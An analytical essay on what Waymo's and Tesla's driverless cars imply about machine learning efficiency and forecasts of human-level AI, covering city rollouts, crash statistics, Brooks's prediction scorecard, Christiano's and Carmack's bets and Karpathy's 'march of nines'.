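Someone with 20 hours of practice can drive, but not very safely. Teenagers crash most often just after they start driving alone, and they are three times as likely as adults to be in a fatal crash, according to *HazAPP*, the plan for a trial of training for parents who teach their children to drive. More than 45% of new drivers' crashes happen because the driver fails to anticipate and respond to a hazard. The plan's examples of hazards include an upcoming lane closure, which Waymo's cars also have trouble with.

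Teenagers' crashes fall by 40% after 18 months. A new driver who covers 10,000 miles a year would have driven 15,000 miles by then, or 30 times the distance in LeCun's example. This is a fairer figure for human drivers, but Waymo's driverless mileage is still 18,000 times as large.

The review *Learning to Drive Safely* found little evidence that driver education, or requiring many supervised hours, gives learners the skills that prevent crashes. Nobody knows how much practice most beginners need to become experts. Part of new drivers' improvement may not be learning. *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* (Day, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) followed newly qualified drivers, who described changes in thrill-seeking as well as in skill.

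Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver. If teenagers' injury crashes were also three times the average, which is only an assumption, the cars would have about 94% fewer than teenagers. LeCun is therefore comparing a beginner who crashes often with a machine that rarely crashes. He counts the beginner as the success and the machine as the failure because only the beginner is allowed to drive everywhere.

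### Quick learning and copied skill

A trained language model is in some ways a better match for the teenager learning to drive than a driving system that starts with random settings. It can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its settings. Engineers call this in-context learning. For example, if a clerk shows the model three invoices rewritten in a company's format, it will usually rewrite a fourth correctly.

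GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical successful human player. LeCun's figure of 20 hours for a teenager to learn to drive counts only practice on the task, and by that measure Astra learned the games at least as efficiently as people. A comparison that includes Astra's earlier training on a huge amount of text should also include the teenager's childhood.

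Driving shows much less sign of this. Starting EMMA's training from Gemini reduced its path error by only 14%. Even if the benefit is larger on harder roads, this result doesn't suggest that such a system would need only 20 hours of practice.

Companies can tolerate slow learning because they need to do it only once. Every teenager starts from the beginning, whereas Waymo installs the same software in all its cars. Copying the software doesn't speed up the learning, but it spreads the data over many cars. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come to about 60,000 for each of its 4,488 cars. They would come to fewer than 14,000 each over the 20,000 cars it reportedly wants by the end of 2027, which is less than a teenager drives in those first 18 months.

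### From Phoenix to San Diego

Moving a trained system to a new place tests learning more directly, because the system keeps its earlier experience, as a person would. Waymo first deployed its cars in Chandler, near Phoenix, in 2020. Video Highlight's *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo*, a summary of an interview with the company's co-chief executive, describes the early work in Phoenix and San Francisco as often specific to the city. Axios reported in August 2026 that Waymo had been working on driverless cars for more than 15 years, so the Chandler deployment came after most of a decade of work. Waymo must have spent much of that time inventing the technology, which it didn't have to do again in other cities.

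In 2023, Waymo described how it prepares for a new city. People first drive a small fleet by hand to give the software context. The cars then drive themselves with specialists on board, while engineers test the software in a virtual copy of the city. By November 2025, when it began driverless operations in Miami, Waymo claimed in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) that the local differences it had to adjust for were "becoming fewer with every city", but it did not say how many there were.

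The dates offer some support for this. Waymo started driving in San Diego, Las Vegas and Detroit around November 2025, according to The Robot Report. In July, about eight months later, Waymo (2026) announced that it would soon run driverless cars in San Diego and Las Vegas, with employees as the first passengers. Detroit wasn't among the four cities in that announcement. According to Waymo, anyone in San Diego could hail a car from October 14.

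Eight months is quick compared with the time Waymo took in Chandler, but a person who moves from Phoenix to San Diego can drive there on the first day. The comparison is a little unfair, because the person doesn't have to prove anything first, and Waymo also has to find depots and obtain permits. *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*, a summary of a press interview, says that expansion can be slower where there are no rules for driverless cars. Separating learning from paperwork would require the number of supervised miles and software changes in each city, rather than just dates.

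### Driving on the left

Driving in London or Tokyo requires a bigger change. In principle, engineers can easily create examples of driving on the left by mirroring a recording of an American street, along with the path the car took. But mirroring also reverses the writing on signs, and the mirrored recording contains no British bus lanes or Japanese road markings.

In January 2026, people were still driving Waymo's fleet of around 24 cars in London to map the city, according to Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026). Local professionals drove tens of thousands of miles, and the company used these drives to train its software in a simulated London. On April 14, Waymo (2026) announced that the cars had begun to drive themselves with specialists at the wheel.

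If the drivers covered 50,000 miles, that was 100 times a learner's practice but only 1/3,400 of the 170 million driverless miles Waymo had then completed in America. On this measure, most of what the software needed for supervised driving had carried over from America. But the London miles can't establish how safe it is there. At Waymo's American rate, its cars would have an average of 0.03 injury crashes in 50,000 miles, so an accident-free start is almost no evidence of safety. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million miles would take 3 million miles without an injury crash.

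To drive in London, Waymo's cars had to learn more than keeping left. Saskia Koopman reports in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* that sirens differ slightly from city to city and that flashing and steady lights can have different meanings. Waymo spent months working with the emergency services. If a police officer who has just reached an emergency tells a car to go through a red light, the car may ask a remote operator whether the person is authorised. Residents of Shoreditch also complained that test cars kept reversing down their narrow street at night.

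Reuters' *US robotaxi group Waymo aims to launch in London* (2026) gave the fourth quarter of 2026 as Waymo's target for the launch. In November the cars were still on trial and Waymo planned to open the service to the public the following year, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*.

Tokyo has taken longer. Trials began in seven wards in April 2025, and 17 months later the cars still had drivers on board, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*. Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* says the cars had driven themselves under supervision over the previous year, through narrow neighbourhood roads and dense crowds. Waymo and its Japanese partners plan to start with a small fleet and expand to about 100 cars, subject to approval, according to Reuters' *Waymo,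 Japanese partners target driverless taxi service in Tokyo in 2027*.

An American who rents a car in London has to cope with the same change within an hour, and mostly does, despite some frightening moments at roundabouts. Waymo's software has needed at least several months and a great many supervised miles. Regulation accounts for some of the delay in going driverless. Britain opened a permit route for driverless taxis in May 2026, but the service that Uber runs in London with Wayve's software didn't use it. Its cars have private-hire licences, which legally require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*), so the driver's presence doesn't prove that the software needs one.

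### Efficiency and the level of skill

Sample efficiency measures how fast a learner improves, not how good it can eventually become. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year for 30 years covers 300,000 miles. Waymo's system learns far more slowly than a person, and its fleet has covered about 900 times that distance. But on the streets where it operates, it has far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver.

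A driverless car's slow learning would count heavily against it under a definition of intelligence like Chollet's, which is based on how efficiently a system learns. A pedestrian has no reason to care how slowly the car learned. LeCun thinks it "entirely possible that we'll have level-five autonomous cars without common sense", according to the interview *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*.

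Efficiency does limit skill where examples are scarce. If a kind of event happens once every *M* miles and a learner needs *k* examples of it, the learner must on average drive

$$D = kM$$

miles. For an event that happens once in 10 million miles, a learner that needs five examples must drive 50 million miles, which Waymo's fleet now covers in about three months. A learner that needs a thousand must drive 10 billion, as much as all of Tesla's customers have driven with FSD. Simulation can supply the missing examples, but only if the engineers already know what kind of event to simulate.

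## What driverless cars have been taken to show about human-level AI

People drew conclusions about machines from driving long before any car could drive itself. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of work that people would continue to do. They wrote, in a chapter called "Why People Still Matter", that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could reproduce what a driver does. In 2010 Google announced that it had self-driving cars.

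The cars soon became evidence for the opposite view. In 2011 Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT used them to show how fast computers were advancing from one field to the next. Frey and Osborne quoted the left-turn passage in *The Future of Employment* (2013) and replied that automation had moved beyond routine factory work. They estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation within ten to twenty years.

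In September 2013, the London School of Economics published an article that discussed driverless cars alongside large data sets (LSE, 2013). According to the article, sensors had become cheap, so companies could collect data on almost any kind of work and build machines to do it. Its examples were long-haul trucking and Google's translation software, which drew on documents that human experts had translated for the United Nations.

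Long Finance's *Future of Employment Presentation Slides* put Levy and Murnane's quotation about left turns beside the licence that Nevada issued to a Google car in 2012. The licence was weak evidence against them, since it came eight years before Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the general public. Their prediction has since failed, and Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than its human benchmark. They were right that nobody would write down a full set of rules for the turn, but they mistook an argument against that method for an argument against all methods. Engineers instead trained neural networks on recorded driving.

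### Promises, a scorecard and two bets

In October 2015 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a fully autonomous car in about three years. The following June he called autonomous driving "a basically solved problem". He promised a drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls, and more than a million robotaxis in 2020. Every year from 2020 to 2023 he forecast that the cars would drive themselves by that December.

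Tesla first gave rides without a safety monitor in January 2026, just over ten years after the three-year forecast. Musk's oldest long-range forecast has been more accurate. In October 2014 he expected that by 2023 people would be able to sleep in their cars and wake up at their destinations. That still isn't possible in a customer's Tesla, but the forecast has missed by a smaller proportion than the three-year one, which was off by a factor of three. He also kept some promises, such as starting a paid service in Austin in June 2025, though with an employee in each car.

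His forecasts for 2026 look no more accurate than his earlier ones. He predicted millions of fully autonomous Teslas in the second half of the year, but the robotaxi fleet had about 1,300 cars in early December. In January he expected to cover between a quarter and half of the United States by the end of the year. By November, Tesla's cars were carrying passengers without a monitor only in parts of Texas and Florida.

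Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded a company that has sold 55 million cleaning robots, made more cautious predictions. He published them with dates on January 1, 2018, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up well but had been slightly too optimistic overall. The table gives his main predictions about driverless taxis.

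| What has to happen in the United States | Brooks's date | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | Not before 2021 | Correct |
| A similar service over wider areas in 10 major cities | Not before 2025 | Correct; Waymo had five cities in 2025 |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | Not before 2028 | Open; Waymo has 15 cities |
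| Passengers choose any start and end point, even within a restricted area | Not before 2032 | Disputed |
| Service on every street in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | Not before 2035 | Open |
| A major city closes a sizeable area to human drivers | Between 2027 and 2031 | Open |

A "not before" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, so a later date is safer. Brooks's "not before" dates still have some value, because Musk and others were promising the same things sooner. But Brooks gave a latest date for only one of these events, the closure of an area to human drivers, and he now thinks that date is in "grave danger".

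Whether Brooks's disputed prediction was right depends on what "driverless" means. He argues that Waymo hasn't delivered what companies promised, because people still intervene remotely. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) nonetheless agreed to count such services towards the 50 cities, which made his own prediction harder to fulfil. He hasn't applied the same rule to the prediction about free choice of start and end points. Waymo's passengers already choose both within a mapped area, although the car decides exactly where to stop. If remote assistance is acceptable, that prediction was too pessimistic by several years.

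Brooks declared the 50-city prediction correct in mid-2026, 18 months before its deadline. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities by December and did not think it could grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo reached 15, so it now needs to grow only 3.3-fold to reach 50, and it has just tripled in a year. Another tripling would bring it to 45. Brooks will probably be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

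Brooks predicts that over the ten years to 2036, the success of driverless taxis will depend on how often people have to intervene, since this determines profit. If so, the rate of remote-assistance stops in California, which has stayed flat, matters more to the business than the crash record. He also predicted that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox would matter, and wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". Three weeks later Tesla began removing its safety monitors, and by late October its cars had driven about 3.6 million miles without a driver. Brooks dismissed Tesla too confidently, though it is not yet a rival to Waymo.

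Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was too optimistic about how soon driverless cars would arrive, as he describes in *Self-driving car bets* (2023). In early 2016 he bet at even odds that driverless ride-hailing would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He put the probability at 60%, made about a dozen such bets, and lost. All the bets depended on the same event, so they are little more informative than one. Christiano thinks he should have said 30% to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

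After losing the bet, he gave a new median estimate of two and a half years, or early 2026, for ten of the 50 largest American cities. Waymo had five cities in 2025 and 15 by November 2026, so it probably reached ten within months of his new estimate. The cars were about three years late on the original bet's forecast of just over seven years.

The programmer John Carmack, who helped create the game *Doom*, has bet Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programming site Stack Overflow, that cars meeting SAE International's definition of Level 5 will be commercially available to passengers in major cities by January 1, 2030. The bet is still open. Under the terms in Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, a major city is any of the ten most populous in the United States. The car must do all the driving in all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies, and the journey must require no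 human attention. The loser gives $10,000 to a charity of the winner's choice.

No company sells a Level 5 ride today, so Atwood is ahead with three years left. The terms could still cause a dispute. Level 5 allows no geographical limits, so a flawless service that covered all ten cities but nowhere else would not meet it, although Carmack might feel that he had won. The ban on human attention follows a sentence about the passenger, so it is unclear whether the ban also covers remote assistance. Manufacturers also assign the SAE level themselves, so a company could claim Level 5 before anyone had shown that its cars could drive everywhere.

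### Cars came late, so human-level AI will too

Brooks titled a post about overdue driverless cars *AGI Has Been Delayed*. The best-developed version of this argument comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. He argues that cars drove well in demonstrations long before anyone could sell the service, and that the delay came from having to remove rare failures. He argues that AI for other human jobs will need the same kind of work, so it will also take years longer than its demonstrations suggest.

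Karpathy has good evidence for the long delay. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, he mentioned a truck that drove itself at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986 and a faultless ride that he had taken in a Waymo car in about 2014. He explained the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. If each takes a time $\tau$, then reducing the failure rate from $f_0$ to $f$ takes

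$$T = \tau \log_{10}\frac{f_0}{f}.$$

He thought that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there, which makes $\tau$ about two years. Musk had made much the same point in 2017, when he said that nobody would want to sleep in a car that worked 99.9% of the time. He forecast then that drivers would be able to sleep in their cars within about two years.

The number of nines depends on what counts as a failure. At least 96% of Waymo's rides in California involve no remote-assistance stop, which is less than two nines. But the cars have an injury crash only about once in 180,000 rides, which is more than five nines. A request for help does far less harm than a crash, so Waymo could start a business long before its cars could work without help.

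Agents appear to gain nines of reliability at a similar speed. On METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5, reducing the odds of failure tenfold on tasks of a fixed length requires a time horizon about 51 times as long, or 5.7 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, that takes 23 months. If agents instead had a constant chance of a fatal mistake per minute, each nine would take 3.3 doublings, or 13 months. On these estimates, an agent that is 90% reliable at some job would need three to six years to reach 99.99%. Nobody has measured agents at that level of reliability, so this is a rough guide at best. But even if Karpathy is right about the nines, the delay could be years rather than decades.

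Critics reply that most software errors don't kill anyone, so most work needs fewer nines of reliability than driving does. Patel put this to Karpathy, citing a figure of one mistake per 400,000 miles for human drivers, or about one every seven years. Karpathy answered that a mistake in important code can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people, and that the possible damage is almost unlimited. Patel added that an agent writes code so quickly that it might do seven years of human work in a much shorter time. An agent with a human error rate per line would therefore make more serious mistakes per week than a person does.

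That is a good answer for banking systems and hospital records, but it doesn't cover most office work. Christiano points out that driving depends unusually heavily on staying alert through long easy periods and handling rare emergencies. Software engineers can think before they act and write tests, so they don't have to make a long series of instant, unchecked decisions. Where checking is easy, an agent can be useful even if it succeeds less than 90% of the time, as OpenAI's researchers already find. Karpathy's argument therefore supports a long delay before companies let agents run critical systems alone, but not before agents do a large share of ordinary work.

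Physical costs also slowed the rollout of driverless cars. Patel noted that a company must build a new car to carry more passengers, whereas running another copy of a language model is cheap. Karpathy agreed, and called bits "a million times easier" than anything in the physical world. He expects laws, insurance and public resistance to slow AI down in other ways, and wondered what the equivalent would be of stopping a Waymo by putting a traffic cone on it. A regulator could presumably stop a language model with an order, as the California DMV did with driverless cars on the freeways.

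Adjusting a forecast of human-level AI for how late driverless cars were also gives very different results depending on whose car forecast is used. Christiano's event took about 1.4 times as long as he had allowed, and what Musk promised within three years took about 3.4 times as long. If someone predicts today that human-level AI will arrive in four years, multiplying by 1.4 moves the date to 2032, and multiplying by 3.4 moves it to 2040. But the cars were hardly late by the standards of the experts Christiano consulted. Most people he spoke to thought even odds for 2023 were too high, and three who worked on self-driving cars thought the idea was crazy.

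Experts on AI are more optimistic than Christiano. When he gave a 30% chance of "transformative AI" by July 2033, the researchers he most respected thought this was too low. He defined transformative AI as systems with as much economic effect as cheap simulations of any human expert. Driverless cars could be taken to show that we should trust the people who work on a technology, which would point to an earlier date for AI, or that we should distrust enthusiasts, which would point to a later one. One technology isn't enough evidence to choose between these lessons, and Christiano himself says that the cars changed his view only slightly.

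Some sceptics have also argued that driverless cars have hardly spread in five or ten years, despite enormous investment. That was a fair complaint when Karpathy spoke, since Waymo had only about 2,000 cars. It now has more than twice as many and provides about ten times as many rides a week as in May 2024. Even so, Karpathy won't call the job finished until the cars are common enough that people no longer need a driving licence.

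### Cars crash less than people, so machines are near human level

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same cars, and say that a machine that drives better than people must have most of what makes people intelligent. They cite Waymo's crash record, which is much better than that of average human drivers on the streets where it operates. They also argue that city driving uses a wide range of human abilities, from recognising objects to guessing what a stranger will do next.

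The crash record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but a car can crash less without understanding more. Waymo's cars are never drunk, tired or distracted by a phone, and they watch in every direction at once. A smoke alarm also keeps watch all night better than any person, and it isn't considered intelligent. The cars also drive within operating limits, on roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. A human driver would crash less too if they stayed on familiar streets and could avoid freeways after a month of problems.

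The cars also get human help, and not only from remote assistants. Brooks describes an app, Honk, through which Waymo pays people around $20 to do jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open, which a taxi driver would do without being asked. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but enough of them waited for human confirmation that they blocked junctions.

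Karpathy went further and told Patel that Waymo hadn't removed the driver but had "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". He admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system, and figures published since then count against his claim. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, so it had removed most of the human work of driving.

How often a machine needs remote help is also a poor measure of its intelligence, because it depends on the difficulty of the machine's surroundings as well as on its abilities. A dishwasher, for example, needs no remote help. Brooks contrasts Waymo with his own company, Robust AI, whose warehouse robots work without remote operators. Those robots have a much easier job, and a worker who doesn't like where one is going can take hold of it and push it elsewhere.

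A weaker version of the argument withstands these objections. Driving through a busy city is not routine work, and a system that learned largely from data now does most of it. Frey and Osborne were right to conclude that a job is no longer safe from automation just because it is non-routine. But we can infer little from this about which jobs will be automated next, or when. They had trucks in mind in 2013, and driverless trucks are still at an early stage 13 years later.

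Patel suggested that much of the decade companies spent on driverless cars went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now have from the start. Putting an AI system to work in a new field might then be like taking a trained driverless car to a new city, which is difficult but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy doubted that language models start with so much of what they need.

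The evidence so far is closer to Karpathy's view. Starting EMMA from Gemini improved its paths by only 14%, on mostly easy roads. Language models that navigated a simulated warehouse perfectly failed to put any laundry in a washing machine. General knowledge helps in new fields, but adapting to one still takes more work than moving driverless cars from Phoenix to San Diego.

### Driving everywhere needs general intelligence

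Brooks and LeCun both cite the absence of a car that can drive itself anywhere, and many people treat this as proof of a gap in machine intelligence. The usual argument is that driving everywhere requires general intelligence and no machine can do it, so machines lack general intelligence.

The argument is invalid as it stands. Becoming a surgeon requires good eyesight, but it doesn't follow that people who aren't surgeons have poor eyesight. To reach its conclusion, the argument needs the converse premise, that any machine with general intelligence could drive everywhere.

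*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* lists seven tasks, including driving, that should be easy once AGI is close. To pass the driving task, Tesla's system would have to make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, on routes between any two places in the United States and in all the weather that people normally drive in. Mistakes that a human driver prevented would also count.

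By the rule of three, 300,000 representative miles without a major mistake would be enough for Tesla to demonstrate this with 95% confidence. Its customers drive that far with FSD within minutes. But Tesla's published figures count crashes and leave out the mistakes that drivers caught in time, so outsiders can't tell how close the system is.

The premise that human-level AI could drive is plausible, but it needs qualifying. A blind person has general intelligence but can't drive. A language model that takes a minute to think could understand a lane closure perfectly but react too slowly to drive at 65 miles per hour, and the best models are too large to run in a car. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which leaves out physical work, AGI could arrive while every car still had a human driver. A machine with human-level intelligence, suitable sensors and quick enough reactions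 should be able to drive everywhere, or learn to do so in weeks. If nobody can build such a machine with all the computing power available, that is some evidence that AI still falls short of human-level intelligence.

Critics of the argument can point to earlier, narrower versions of it that failed. Levy and Murnane used the left turn as an example of what computers couldn't do, and driverless cars now make it thousands of times a day. Many engineers doubted that a car with only cameras could carry passengers without a driver, and Tesla's robotaxis do so on selected streets. Brooks did not expect passengers to be able to choose any start and end point until 2032. Each time, the part of driving that machines couldn't yet do seemed to require real understanding, until engineers found a way to do it with more data, better maps or a remote assistant.

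This pattern is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a single manoeuvre that machines will never manage. It is weaker evidence that they will be able to drive everywhere, because the successes came inside operating limits that companies could tighten when something went wrong, and Level 5 has no such limits. Waymo's cars still entered closed freeway lanes after several repairs, as one would expect if they lack a general understanding of closures. But engineers may fix that too without giving the cars much understanding of anything else. LeCun, who has used the absence of a Level 5 car as evidence against machine intelligence, accepts that a car might reach that level without common sense. If he is right, the arrival of such a car won't prove that machines have general intelligence.

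### Research mathematics before driving everywhere

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, yet no machine can drive wherever a typical adult can. Most adults can learn to drive, but very few could solve even one of those problems. If intelligence were a single scale on which driving ranked below research mathematics, a machine that could do the mathematics should already have mastered driving. It follows that machines don't gain abilities in the order people find them difficult, and that "human level" has no single meaning for them.

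Hans Moravec, a roboticist, described a similar pattern in the 1980s, now called Moravec's paradox. It was easier to make a computer play checkers like an adult than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. The usual explanation is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving, but very little time to improve abstract reasoning. Sight feels effortless to us because we don't notice the hard work involved. Christiano draws on this when he suggests that driving could be at least as hard for a machine as being an engineer or a scientist.

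One objection is that people remember only the surprising cases. Multiplication is harder for people than for computers, and folding laundry is easier. But recognising a printed digit is easy for both, and proving some famous conjectures has been hard for both. A full list of tasks might show only a weak connection between what is easy for people and what is hard for machines.

Another difficulty with Moravec's explanation is that it may fit a robot's trouble with laundry better than it fits driverless cars. If the main obstacle were reproducing the perception that evolution took so long to develop, the cars should fail mostly at seeing. But in several of the best-documented failures of 2025 and 2026, Waymo's cars had detected what they needed to. They stopped for a school bus and then moved off, and they slowed for a flood and then drove in. Understanding what a school bus's stop arm is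 for is not a skill that humans inherited from earlier animals.

The kind of data available explains at least as well as evolution does why mathematics came before driving. A developer can train a model on millions of automatically checked mathematical problems, but nobody can as easily generate freeway closures that are sure to match real ones. On this view, the order reflects how easily practice data can be produced and has little to do with evolution.

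People also judge the two tasks by different rules. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, while a passenger needs every ride to end safely. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of ten, the attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct answer. Its chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%.$$

A researcher would be delighted with that. A car that completed 99.5% of its rides without a crash would crash on one ride in 200. Astra's FrontierMath score is much better than this example, but we still judge a mathematical system by its best results and a car by its worst, which makes mathematics look easier for machines than it is.

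These objections weaken Moravec's explanation more than the case against a single ladder of abilities, which requires only that machines acquire abilities in a different order from people. Brooks's 2018 list of predictions shows how badly the ladder can mislead even a careful forecaster. He expected an AI system with a continuing existence at the level of a mouse no earlier than 2030, a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog no earlier than 2048, and a robot with a six-year-old's understanding of other people no earlier than 2050. Those predictions may all turn out to be correct, but they did not allow for a system that could do research mathematics before reaching the level of a mouse.

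### Current forecasts and the place of driving

Some forecasters of human-level AI give driving a large role, and others leave it out. The dates in the table below refer to different things, so they can't show who is most optimistic.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Role of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI is at least ten years away | A main source of his intuitions |
| Christiano, July 2023 | 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033 | Made him slightly more cautious |
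| Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey | 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply by 2047, and of full automation of every occupation by 2116 | One of the tasks that machines must do |
| Brooks, 2018 list | No robot with a six-year-old's understanding of people before 2050 | Tracked in the same yearly scorecard |

Fortune (2025) reported Karpathy's estimate as a warning that companies were exaggerating what agents could do. His opinion of agents then changed. According to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he called them "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. He still finds errors, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. The agents no longer make simple syntax errors, but they build on wrong assumptions without checking them and don't ask when they are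 confused.

He may still hold the ten-year estimate. An agent can improve enormously and still need a person to watch it, as Tesla's cars did for years. But he made the estimate before he changed his mind about agents, so it would be a mistake to quote it as his view of today's models.

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave dates for human-level AI without having to give reasons, so nobody knows how many were thinking about cars. But the survey's definition of human-level AI covers every task, so machines can't meet it until they drive better and more cheaply than people do. Anyone who accepts the survey's 2047 date should therefore expect a car that matches human drivers on every kind of road by then.

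Rob Wiblin reviewed the evidence from the first half of 2026 in an episode of his 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in July. The episode's summary lists software tasks that take people a full day, Anthropic's rapidly growing revenue, progress on famous mathematical problems, and Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80% of its code. Driving isn't on the list, which is reasonable for a forecast about office work or AI research, since the systems that matter there don't need to drive.

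The omission of driverless cars is stranger in the other half of the episode, where Wiblin finds the evidence less decisive than it looks and counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. He judges the size of that gap from simulated vending machines, a group of agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop with AI managers. These experiments are small and odd, whereas Waymo's cars do messy work in public more than half a million times a week, and police, regulators and insurers record the results.
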